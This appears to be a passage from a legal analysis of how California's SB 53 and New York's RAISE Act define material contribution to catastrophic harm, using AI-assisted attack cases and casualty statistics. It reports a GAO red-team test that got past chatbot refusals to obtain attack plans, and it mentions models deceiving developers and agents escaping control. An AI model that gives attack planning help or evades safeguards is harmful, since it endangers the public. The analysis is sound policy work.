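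A California court would probably start with this test when interpreting SB 53, since judges know it well and the standard instruction already defines it in terms of contribution. But the legislature did not use the test's familiar wording, so one could argue that it meant something looser. The AI laws also use "material" elsewhere to mean important, as in a "material modification" to a framework. In that sense, significant help might be a material contribution even if the attacker could have managed without it.

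The looser reading makes more sense in a disclosure law than in a negligence suit. In a negligence suit, it could make a company pay for harm that would have happened anyway, which seems unfair. The AI laws mostly govern what a company must study and publish. Still, a developer cannot plan for every way its model might make a crime more convenient, so California is more likely to use the substantial-factor test.

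### New York's deleted clause

The June 2025 RAISE text used "caused or materially enabled" instead of "materially contribute". Enabling something means making it possible, which sounds like a stricter requirement than contributing to it. A model that saves an experienced attacker several weeks of work may contribute to the attack even though it does not make the attack possible.

SB 1047 used both "materially contribute" and "materially enable" in one sentence, which is some evidence that its drafters saw a difference between them. According to AGORA's copy, the bill excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the software's ability to "cause or materially enable the harm". That wording would be needlessly complicated if the two phrases meant the same thing.

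The June 2025 text also had a special rule for harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted. As AGORA's copy shows, such harm counted as the result of a developer's activities only if all of these conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- Different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

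Each of the 40 attackers in variant (a) would be an intervening human actor, and the foreseeability condition would have been awkward to apply to them. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will misuse its model, but any particular user is unlikely to. Almost no misuse would have qualified if "probable consequence" referred to the individual attacker, but nearly all of it might have if the phrase referred to misuse by someone.

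The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has no such clause. The best argument that this lowered the threshold is that New York removed an explicit limit from a law it had already enacted. At least one condition seems to be gone entirely, because the new definition doesn't depend on whether the developer could have prevented the harm. The new text also requires only that a risk be "foreseeable", which it can be without being probable.

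However, New York replaced the whole article to match California's wording, so the clause may have been dropped without anyone deciding to reject it. A court could still restore much of its content through ordinary tort principles, under which an unforeseeable crime by someone else can break the causal chain. The new text also keeps the sentence that lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible, but this is weak evidence because that sentence already appeared alongside the clause in the 2025 text and so was not written to replace it.

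The change in the law's purpose matters more. The 2025 text prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so it made sense to limit responsibility for other people's crimes. In a law about assessment and disclosure, a preventability condition would exempt the dangers that no safeguard can reduce, which the public has a strong interest in knowing about. On balance, the deletion removes the preventability condition but leaves the causal standard uncertain.

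### Cases about helping wrongdoers

Developers may also rely on three recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions that protected companies from liability for what others did with their products or services.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued social-media companies for aiding and abetting it. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. It was not enough that ISIS used the platforms and the companies did little to stop it. The companies also had to have assisted the attack itself, not just ISIS as an enterprise.

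Mexico faced the same difficulty in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), when it accused seven gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. Justice Kagan noted that the complaint did not identify any particular criminal sale that a manufacturer had assisted (opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). A company can be liable for aiding a broad category of crimes, but only if its help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The Court found that Mexico's allegations did not come close to that standard.

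*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, is the case closest in wording to the AI laws. Music companies had won a judgment of more than $1 billion against an internet provider whose customers were pirating their work, and the Supreme Court rejected it. Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* explains that a provider is liable only if it intended its customers to infringe. Only encouraging infringement or providing a service tailored to it can show that intent. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, as Kirkland & Ellis (2026) also reported. According to Mondaq, a lower court had in effect allowed "material contribution" as a third route to liability, which the Supreme Court refused to recognize.

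*Cox* is weak support for a developer's argument that offering a general-purpose service is not a material contribution to its users' crimes, because all three cases were about culpable assistance under federal law. The AI definition does not require the developer to intend, encourage or know about an attack, and a company can contribute to a harm without being to blame for it. The gun-liability statute in the Mexico case treats blame and contribution separately. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, it requires both a knowing violation of law and proof that the violation was "a proximate cause" of the harm. The Court rejected Mexico's claim for lack of culpable assistance and did not decide whether the manufacturers' conduct contributed to the violence.

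A chatbot also differs from the platforms in *Taamneh* because it gives advice when it answers a bomber's questions, although its developer has usually tried to prevent this. The Court reasoned in part that nobody had accused the platforms of advising ISIS or giving it special treatment.

The cases show that a lot can depend on whether a claim concerns particular crimes or a general pattern. Mexico could plausibly say that some illegal sales had happened and that the manufacturers knew it, but it could not connect a manufacturer to a specific sale. Investigators of many small attacks might similarly have good evidence that a model increased the number of attacks but no proof that it contributed to any particular one.

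### Information that is already public

The exclusion for public information applies only if a source other than a foundation model contains the information in "a substantially similar form". SB 1047's version applied to information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". The enacted laws broadened the exclusion by dropping "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person", so a specialist paper that few people could find or understand may count as a public source.

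Much of what a model can tell an attacker is probably already public. It is harder to say whether the exclusion still applies when the model selects the useful parts, corrects the attacker's mistakes and tailors the answer to their situation.

A developer would say that the exclusion covers an answer assembled from public facts. Selecting facts does not create new ones, and a patient reader could have assembled the same facts in a library. The word "substantially" also allows for differences in wording and arrangement. If any change of wording disqualified an answer, the exclusion would almost never apply, because models usually write their own sentences instead of copying a source.

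The opposite argument relies on the word "form". The legislature could have excluded all information whose content was public, but it excluded only information that is public in a similar form. Facts scattered across 50 documents, some of them wrong, are not in a form similar to one set of correct instructions for a particular person. The argument is stronger when an attacker describes a plan and receives from the model the reasons it would fail, because nobody has published a review of that plan.

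The weapons limb supports this argument too, because it covers "expert-level assistance" and not just information. Human experts also work largely from published knowledge, and people pay them for their judgment about which parts matter. If help based on public facts never counted, the limb would cover little more than the disclosure of secrets.

The exclusion is probably best read as depending on what the model added. It covers a general explanation that matches a textbook, even if the model words it more clearly, but not a diagnosis of one attacker's specific problem. The hardest case is one where the model only selected information, and a court might ask whether a public source already offers a comparable guide or whether the attacker would have had to assemble one. The definition doesn't address conversations that mix these kinds of help, though a developer assessing the risk would have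 to separate them.

It is also unclear how to treat public text that a model wrote. If someone posts an AI-written guide on a website, the website is a public source, but the information in it came from a foundation model. If the website counts, a later model's output of the same information would fall outside the definition because an earlier model's output had been published. Developers would have to find out whether a person or a model wrote each page if AI-written pages didn't count.

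The exclusion gives a developer little protection in variant (c), because it covers only information that a model outputs. An agent that flies a drone into a crowd does more than output information, even if flying instructions are publicly available.

### Harm in combination with other software

The exclusion for other software matters when a model is only one part of a larger system. For example, an armed drone may run on ordinary flight software. A frontier model that wrote the part of that software that identifies people as targets very likely contributed materially to the casualties, but one that wrote only the help menu did not.

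This exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. It may still be useful in practice by making clear that a developer is not responsible for everything a larger system does merely because its model is a component, but can still be responsible when another program carried out the last step.

The test in SB 1047 was instead the model's contribution to the other software's ability to cause harm. Under the enacted wording, a model might greatly improve a drone's software and still fall within the exclusion if the improvement played no part in the casualties that followed.

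### Thirty attacks without the model, forty with it

The hardest causal problem is distributed uplift, in which the model's effect is visible only in the total number of attacks. If there would have been 30 attacks in a year without the model but there were 40 with it, each with four casualties, then the model added ten attacks and 40 casualties. That is a quarter of the year's attacks, but nobody can identify which ten the model caused.

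Even if a court sums the whole year, the added harm of 40 is below the required 51, but the total of 160 is far above it. So whether the threshold is met depends partly on whether the statute counts all the harm in attacks the model helped or only the harm it added.

The number of attacks that would have happened anyway makes a large difference:

| Attacks without the model | Added attacks | Added casualties | Chance that the model caused a given attack |
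|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 28 | 12 | 48 | 30% |
| 27 | 13 | 52 | 32.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 19 | 21 | 84 | 52.5% |

The last column assumes that investigators have no evidence to tell the attacks apart. The chance that the model caused a given attack is then the number of added attacks divided by 40, which exceeds one half only if the model more than doubled the number of attacks. Negligence law usually requires proof that something is more likely than not, and according to the notes to California's instruction, an even chance is not enough. With a baseline of 20 to 27 attacks, the model adds more than 50 casualties, but nobody could prove on these figures alone that it caused any particular attack.

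The baseline is also an estimate, since nobody can observe the same year without the model. Attack numbers vary by chance. If attacks are independent and average 30 a year, about one year in 20 will have 40 or more even if nothing has changed. An attorney general could not reliably distinguish a baseline of 27 from one of 28, even though the added harm passes the threshold with only one of them.

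### Total harm or added harm

The difference between the two measures is clearest when a model speeds up every attack but causes none. Suppose all 40 attackers would have struck anyway, with the same number of casualties, but the model let each strike a few days earlier. The added harm is zero, while the total harm in attacks the model helped is still 160 casualties.

A model may be a but-for cause of each victim's injury even if it only changed the day of the attack. An attack on Tuesday hurts different people from an attack on Friday, so someone injured on Tuesday would have been safe without the model, even though someone else would have been hurt instead. A count of added harm offsets the victims against the people who were spared, but a negligence suit is about the person who was injured.

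The text of the AI laws fits a count of total casualties better than a count of only the increase. It refers to a contribution to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", not to an increase in the number of people hurt. In ordinary English, a tutor can contribute to the success of 50 students even if some of them would have passed anyway. A legislature that wanted to count only the increase could have referred to 50 additional casualties.

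The argument for measuring added harm rests on the law's purpose. SB 53's committee analysis said the bill would focus on marginal risk, and a model that adds no casualties adds little marginal risk. But the exclusion for public information is already a specific way of focusing on marginal risk. It is not obvious that courts should also subtract every attack that would have happened anyway, especially when the number of those attacks is so uncertain.

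Using the total does not necessarily mean counting all 160 casualties in the 30-to-40 case, because the model must have contributed materially to the harm. Two situations could produce the same figures. In one, ten novices could not have attacked without the model, while 30 experienced attackers consulted it and learned nothing useful. The model contributed to ten attacks and 40 casualties under any sensible standard. In the other, all 40 attackers were equally skilled, and the model raised each one's chance of success from 75 percent to 100 percent. The model significantly helped every attacker, so under the looser standard it contributed to all 160 casualties.

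### Can a contribution to the total be enough?

*Rutherford* provides the best legal support for finding a contribution without identifying the attacks that depended on it. Medical science could not show which asbestos fibers had started Rutherford's cancer. The California Supreme Court held that his family could instead prove causation by showing that his exposure to the company's product was a substantial factor in his total dose of asbestos, and therefore in his risk of cancer.

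Experts testified that the risk of asbestos-related cancer rises with the total dose, so every significant exposure adds to the risk. Nobody could trace the effect of a single fiber, so requiring plaintiffs to prove it would defeat valid claims. The court therefore treated a substantial contribution to the risk as a substantial factor in causing the disease. The but-for test has little role in such cases, and the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* quote a decision that refused to adopt it from a legal malpractice case.

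Under this approach, the model would be a substantial factor in every attack by the 40 equally skilled attackers. It supplied a quarter of each attacker's chance of success, which is well above negligible. All 160 casualties would count, even though the model added only 40. If causation had to be proved separately for each attack under the more-likely-than-not standard, none of the casualties would count.

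There are good reasons to doubt that a court would extend *Rutherford* this far. The case set a special rule for asbestos-related cancer, with its own jury instruction. It involved one victim with a known disease and many possible sources, whereas diffuse attacks involve many victims and one suspected source. Rutherford's family also had to prove that he had encountered the company's product, so an attorney general would at least have to show that each attacker used the model. The origin of a tumor may be impossible to trace, but attackers can leave chat logs and notes that show what they learned, and the court refused to relax the burden of proof any further where ordinary evidence was available.

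*Rutherford* also discusses two older ways of dealing with uncertain causes. In *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters fired toward the plaintiff and a single pellet hit his eye, so the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. That rule does not help much with diffuse attacks, where the uncertainty is about whether the model made a difference, not which of two wrongdoers did. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which involved a drug made by about 200 companies, led to a rule that bases a manufacturer's responsibility on its share of the market. A similar proportional rule would assign the model a quarter of each attack, or one casualty out of four, for a total of 40, which equals the added harm.

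None of this matters if each attack is a separate incident, because adding to the yearly total cannot raise any one incident above four casualties. The problem is easier if a group's whole campaign is one incident, because a court could then decide whether the model contributed materially to the campaign's casualties without identifying which attacks would not have happened otherwise. Good evidence that the model let the group carry out 40 attacks instead of 30 might be enough, provided the court measures total harm.

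Because the definition concerns future risk, a developer also has less need to identify individual attacks. It has to judge whether its model "will" materially contribute to casualties, and it can base that judgment on how much the model helps groups of test users, without knowing which of them would have failed without the model. Identifying specific attacks matters later, when the developer must decide whether harm that has already happened resulted from a catastrophic risk and is therefore reportable.

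## What recorded attacks show about casualties and AI help

The worked example assumes that each of the 40 attacks leaves exactly four casualties, but casualty counts in real attacks vary widely. This matters because the definition of catastrophic risk is forward-looking, so a developer has to judge whether any single future attack might cause more than 50 casualties, even if most hurt only a few people. The developer would have some evidence to start from, because police and prosecutors have described attackers consulting chatbots in several cases since January 2025.

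### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack (Michigan Public, 2025). He asked about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device" (MPR News, 2025).

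Livelsberger shot himself just before the explosion, which caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025). Under the AI laws, the casualty count would be zero or one, because minor injuries do not count and it is unclear whether an attacker's own death does. McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force.

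*Seven injured victims in Las Vegas*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalog of harms linked to AI, describes the information the attacker sought as publicly available. This is plausible, since anyone can look up a state's fireworks law, but it is not an official finding. If it is accurate for everything he asked, the exclusion for public information might also apply.

The Las Vegas case fails the conduct test, because a person carried out the attack and the chatbot only answered questions. It also fails the size test by a wide margin. It is uncertain whether the model contributed materially, since police mostly described what Livelsberger asked, not how he used the answers. The case meets the single-incident test, because one explosion is one incident on any reading.

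Guy Bartkus died and four other people were injured when his bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, according to CBS News. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying large quantities of an explosive precursor, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*.

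Press accounts differ on who used the chatbot. The Kyabram Free Press, an Australian newspaper, reports that, according to the federal complaint, Bartkus asked an AI chat application about explosives three days before Park visited him in January. The Los Angeles Times (2025) also reports that Bartkus did research on that date, but Fox News attributes the chatbot search to Park. The first version seems more likely because two outlets give matching details from the complaint.

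The AI's contribution is harder to isolate here than in Las Vegas. Park allegedly supplied the chemicals and ran experiments with Bartkus in a garage, and investigators found handwritten explosive equations at Park's home. A developer could argue that Bartkus would have learned the same things from Park. The case fails the conduct and size tests anyway, because people carried out the bombing and it caused at most five casualties.

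### Other attacks since 2025

The evidence of AI use is more mixed in other cases. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before he stabbed three classmates in May 2025, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. In June 2025, a man arrested for throwing an explosive device onto New York subway tracks claimed that he had "used AI" to help make it, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research group. Such a claim shows only that the attacker thought AI had helped him.

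India's National Investigation Agency has alleged that a man accused over the November 2025 Red Fort car blast in Delhi, which killed 11 people, used ChatGPT to research rocket-borne explosives. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), which misdates the blast to 2024, describes him as the group's "in-house engineer". Because the research was about rockets and the deaths came from a car bomb, ChatGPT may have contributed nothing to those deaths, even if it gave him excellent help.

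The largest casualty count was in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that the shooting killed eight people and injured more than 25, and that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about gun violence scenarios. OpenAI had banned the account months earlier but had not told the police. One victim's family has sued the company. Even if every injury were serious, the shooting would fall short of the threshold unless the website's "more than 25" understates the number of injured by at least 17.

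A January 2025 fire in California may be the only one of these cases to meet the size test. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports a think tank's statement that the man accused of starting the fire had used ChatGPT to plan it. The fire killed 12 people and destroyed 6,800 buildings, so an average loss of about $147,000 per building would bring the damage to $1 billion. But the think tank's statement is not a court finding, arson is not on the list of conduct, and people probably don't need much help from a model to start a fire.

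| Attack | Reported harm | Source of the claim about AI | Tests it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 7 minor injuries; attacker dead | Police | Conduct, size |
| California fire, January 2025 | 12 dead; 6,800 buildings destroyed | Think tank | Conduct; contribution doubtful |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | 4 injured; attacker dead | Federal complaint | Conduct, size |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | 3 stabbed | Researchers | Conduct, size |
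| Red Fort, November 2025 | 11 dead | Indian investigators | Conduct, probably size; contribution doubtful |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 dead, more than 25 injured | Press reports | Conduct, probably size |

No attack in the table involved a drone, but police and prosecutors have described drone plots. US prosecutors charged at least five people over an alleged plan to fly explosive-laden drones at a mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn in June 2026 and shoot people as they fled. *5 charged in plot to attack Trump's UFC event, DOJ says* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that thousands attended and that the FBI had learned of the plot only four days before the event. The Justice Department announced a further arrest on 19 June in *Belfair, Washington, man arrested by FBI in connection to planned attack* (2026). A court in Phoenix sentenced Marvin Aneer Jalo in May 2026 for planning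 to bomb a Pride parade and attack the fleeing crowd with a "bomb drone", according to *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson, 2026).

The two drone plots show that attackers may aim at dense crowds, where one successful attack could cause more than 50 casualties. They are not evidence of AI help, because officials are not known to have blamed a chatbot in either case.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in the Netherlands, identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). Using their own database, Broekaert and Webber found a rise in such cases (*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, 2025). Neither count measures how much the AI helped. As chatbots become everyday tools, more attackers will have used one,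 so the number of cases would grow even if the models made no difference.

### How much models help with conventional attacks

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of uplift for conventional attacks, meaning how much access to a model increases what attackers can do or how often they succeed. Such a study might give similar people the same planning task and let only half of them use a model. The existing evidence comes from tests of what models will provide and from interviews with militants.

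The most direct official test is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. Two of the platforms produced plans for a vehicle bomb designed to cause mass casualties, one produced a plan for a drone attack on the electrical grid, and one produced a plan for a firearms attack on the grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, suspended accounts or applied other safeguards every time, but the investigators got around these with common techniques.

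GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It concluded that the information was not new, but the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. This is good evidence that models can save an attacker time, but weaker evidence about casualties, because nobody carried out the plans and no comparison group worked without AI. The investigators may also have been better than a typical attacker at judging which answers were sound.

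Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog on terrorist use of the internet, ran a broader test, which it announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. The group sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. ICCT describes this as a third of the models giving help, but the figure is a share of responses.

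The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those on operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. Most of the 27 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and some were far too small to count as frontier models under the AI laws. The 32 percent figure therefore does not measure how the models covered by those laws behave.

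The same watchdog also keeps a tracker of more than 30 real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though a link does not show that the AI contributed to a death. The total is already above 50, but it comes from many separate events and at least 11 different AI tools, so it might not meet the threshold even under a law that counted yearly deaths for each model.

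ICCT describes Cambridge University research in which Boko Haram members said of AI that they "use it a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful. These members are in a good position to know how they work, but their impressions can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

Other researchers are more cautious. GNET considers it difficult to determine how much AI contributed to the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, most of AI's help to attackers will come as small improvements to many attacks, which are the hardest kind to detect in any one case.

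### Most attacks are small, but a few are very large

The Global Terrorism Database, which covers more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 through 2020, could be used to estimate how often a conventional attack causes more than 50 casualties. Its overview does not give the share of bombings or drone attacks above that level, so an analyst would have to calculate it from the individual cases. The records also end two years before ChatGPT's release and do not cover the recent spread of drones.

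The average number of casualties per attack limits the share of attacks that can exceed 50 casualties. *Global Terrorism Falls to a Decade Low but Western Fatalities Surge* reports 1,139 deaths in 1,045 terrorist incidents in Pakistan in 2025. That total allows for at most 22 incidents with 51 deaths each, so no more than about 2 percent of the incidents can have killed more than 50 people. The true share is probably much lower, though these figures leave out injuries. Similarly, in the worked example, if attacks average four casualties, at most 7.8 percent of them can exceed 50.

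An average does not show how likely the largest attacks are. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that their severity follows a power law, in which frequency falls steadily as severity rises but much more slowly than under a bell curve. This finding challenged the common view that the worst attacks are outliers, different in kind from ordinary ones. Clauset and Young had earlier found the same pattern in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, using a database of more than 19,900 events in 187 countries.

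The basic formula is P(x) ∝ x^(−α), where x is the number of casualties in an attack and a higher α means that large attacks are rarer. The chance that an attack exceeds x casualties is proportional to x^(−(α−1)). With an illustrative α of 2.5, attacks with more than 50 casualties are about 2.8 times as common as those with more than 100, and about 32 times as common as those with more than 500. Attacks with more than 50 casualties average about 150.

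Large attacks are much less likely if the distribution has no heavy tail. Suppose casualties average four but follow an exponential curve, in which each extra casualty makes an attack rarer by the same proportion. The chance that an attack exceeds 50 casualties is then about one in 270,000, and the chance that at least one of 40 attacks does so is only 0.015 percent. A developer who looked only at the average attack could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

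Past attacks, including those with conventional weapons, support the view that casualties are heavy-tailed, meaning a few attacks kill or injure far more people than most. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people. Clauset and Young cite the 1998 car bombing in Nairobi, which injured or killed more than 5,200.

Later work accepts the pattern but does not settle its cause. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) notes a similar pattern within insurgencies and argues that frequent small events can help us understand rare large ones. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) compares two explanations. In one, states and terrorists compete over which planned attacks succeed, and larger plans are much less likely to survive. In the other, militant cells merge and break up, and a cell's size determines how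 severe its attacks are.

These explanations imply different effects of AI on attacks. If the main obstacle is carrying out a large plan before the police notice, a model that shortens planning could raise the share of very large attacks. If severity depends on having many members, a model that helps lone attackers may mostly add small attacks, unless it can replace the missing people. Neither paper considered AI, and many mechanisms can produce a power law, according to the second, so the historical share of very large attacks may not apply to AI-assisted ones.

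Terrorism databases generally count all injuries as casualties, while the AI laws count only deaths and serious injuries. The seven people hurt in Las Vegas could appear as seven casualties in a database and as none under SB 53. If only a quarter of recorded casualties were deaths or serious injuries, an attack would need more than 200 recorded casualties to pass the legal threshold of 50. With an α of 2.5, such attacks are one-eighth as common as those with more than 50 recorded casualties. If 0.5 percent of attacks in the database had more than 50 casualties, only about 0.06 percent would pass the legal threshold.

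### The chance of at least one large attack

Let p be the share of attacks that cause more than 50 casualties as the laws count them. If each of N attacks independently has probability p of doing so, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The two values of p in the table are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from a database. They are about as far apart as the results of the two ways of counting injuries. As in the earlier example, there would be 30 attacks a year without the model and 40 with it.

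| Share above 50 casualties (p) | 30 attacks | 40 attacks | Increase from 30 to 40 | 400 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 18% | 4 percentage points | 87% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5 percentage points | 18% |

With the higher value, a series of attacks that mostly hurt a few people each has almost a one-in-five chance of including one that passes the size test by itself. That attack would pass even under the event reading, because casualties don't need to be added across attacks. It must still involve listed conduct, which includes an unsupervised agent's attack in variant (c) but not a chatbot's advice to a human bomber.

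The model accounts for about four percentage points of the 18 percent chance for 40 attacks, because the 30 attacks that would have happened anyway already carry a 14 percent chance. If the ten extra attacks came from novices with a p of 0.1 percent, they would add less than one point.

The model could also make each attack more dangerous. If it raised p from 0.5 to 1 percent, the chance over the same 30 attacks would rise from 14 to 26 percent, a much larger increase than from adding ten ordinary attacks. A developer that tests only whether its model makes attacks more common would miss this effect.

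Forty attacks is also a large number for one model. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, from every cause and with or without AI. The worked example is much worse than the recorded cases, though AI agents that could carry out attacks cheaply might change that.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The formula assumes every attack has the same p, but differences between attackers hardly change the result if the average stays the same. Suppose four of the 40 attackers each have a 5 percent chance of exceeding 50 casualties and the other 36 have no chance. The average is still 0.5 percent, and the chance of at least one large attack is 18.5 percent instead of 18.2 percent.

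Shared causes matter much more. If 40 attackers get the same method from the same model, they may all fail or all be unusually dangerous. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the method works well enough to give each attack a 5 percent chance of exceeding 50 casualties, and that otherwise no attack can exceed 50. The average p is again 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one large attack falls to about 9 percent. But if the method does work, there will be two large attacks on average.

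Attacks also affect one another. An early success may inspire imitators, while early failures may lead the police or the developer to stop later attacks. A response to early small attacks can lower the chance of at least one large attack, but measures taken after the first large attack come too late to do so. It is hard to say whether the simple formula's estimates are too high or too low overall, so they are best treated as rough.

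The value of p, the chance that an AI-assisted attack causes more than 50 casualties, is even less certain. Suppose a developer has records of 30 such attacks, none with more than 50 casualties. That would be weak evidence that p is small, because even if p were 0.5 percent, there would be an 86 percent chance of this result. The developer would have to wait for about 600 attacks, none of them that large, to rule out a p of 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

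### When is a risk foreseeable and material?

Because "foreseeable" and "material" are undefined, it is unclear whether an 18 percent chance or a 2 percent chance is enough, so a developer first has to decide which risks it must foresee.

After the Las Vegas explosion and the GAO tests, a developer could hardly claim that AI-assisted bombing was an unforeseeable type of event. Because casualty figures are heavy-tailed, it is also foreseeable that a few attacks in a long series will cause far more casualties than the rest.

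However, the evidence for conventional attacks is mostly about conduct that doesn't count under the laws. People carried out every attack in the table of recorded cases, and none involved an unsupervised agent. A developer could therefore argue that the only foreseeable attacks are ones carried out by people, which don't count, and that attacks by unsupervised agents aren't yet foreseeable.

This argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents, because a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. If a developer's own tests showed that an agent could select targets and operate drones without supervision, the lack of a past attack would be a weak excuse. Attacks run by humans would still help show how many people want to attack and how severe the results can be.

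"Material" could describe only the probability of the harm, or its probability and size together. The first reading has some support in the text, because the definition already sets a minimum size. The second is closer to how people usually judge risk, since a 2 percent chance of a massacre clearly matters even if the same chance of a minor accident may not. Every risk under the definition involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it seems reasonable to count a fairly low probability as material. A 2 percent yearly chance could then qualify, 18 percent almost certainly would, and the 0.015 percent from the exponential curve probably would not.

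A developer must also decide which attacks go into the calculation. With a p of 0.5 percent, there are at least three possible answers:

- If the model contributes materially to all 40 attacks, the chance of a large attack with its help is 18 percent.
- If it contributes materially only to the ten attacks that would not have happened otherwise, the chance is 4.9 percent.
- If only the increase in the yearly chance matters, the answer is 4.2 percentage points. This is slightly lower because one of the other 30 attacks might have exceeded 50 casualties anyway.

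The laws' wording better supports one of the first two answers, just as it better supports counting total casualties rather than added ones. The laws refer to a "materially increased" catastrophic risk when they describe models that deceive their developers, so the drafters could have used similar wording here but did not. The choice between 18 and 4.9 percent then depends on what counts as a material contribution to each attack.

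The time period can matter as much as the choice of attacks, and the laws don't specify one. At 40 attacks a year, a p of 0.05 percent gives a 2 percent chance in one year but 18 percent over ten years. The developer could argue that it will replace the model long before then, so each model carries only a small part of the ten-year risk. That argument is less convincing for an open-weight model, which people can keep using after the developer replaces it.

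Developers are the first to make these judgments, in their own assessments. A developer that estimated a 2 percent chance and called it immaterial would have a reasonable good-faith defense against a false-statement charge. The defense would be much weaker if the developer's own records supported an estimate of 18 percent, or if it had never considered that casualties vary between attacks.

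## Duties below the threshold and proposals to count aggregate harm

A developer may conclude that no single attack aided by its model is likely to cause more than 50 casualties. It might still have to report a much smaller attack, because two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require only one death or injury.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them | One death or bodily injury |
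| Loss of control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury |
| Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Disputed |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a theft of model weights is reportable if it results in "bodily injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk requires "serious injury". The New York and Illinois texts contain the same distinction. A minor injury such as a cut hand could therefore make a theft reportable, though it would not count toward the catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 people.

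### When one small attack is reportable

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, removes the model's safeguards and uses it to plan a bombing that injures one person, the developer must report the theft. If 40 people got the same advice through ordinary accounts and each carried out a bombing, the developer might not have to report any of the bombings.

One reason for this difference is that a developer can close an account but cannot recall a stolen copy, so the danger from a theft continues after the first attack. Still, the state may learn little about that danger, because the reportable event is the theft itself. If the stolen copy is used in 39 more attacks, the developer "may" amend its report but does not have to.

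Open-weight models are a harder case. A developer that publishes its weights authorizes people to download them, but its license may forbid removing the safeguards. Someone who removes them anyway has arguably made an unauthorized modification, which could be reportable if it results in an injury. A developer would reply that "unauthorized modification" refers to security breaches, since "modification" appears between "access" and "exfiltration".

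Loss of control matters most for variant (c), where one unsupervised agent carries out all 40 attacks. The statutes do not specify whose control counts. An agent that follows its user's orders is arguably still under control, but a developer that cannot stop it from attacking people has lost control of it in the ordinary sense. Whether the attacks count as loss of control probably depends on whether anyone could still stop the agent. If the user could call it off, the attacks look like misuse, but if nobody could, the first attack would already be reportable and there would be no need to add up casualties.

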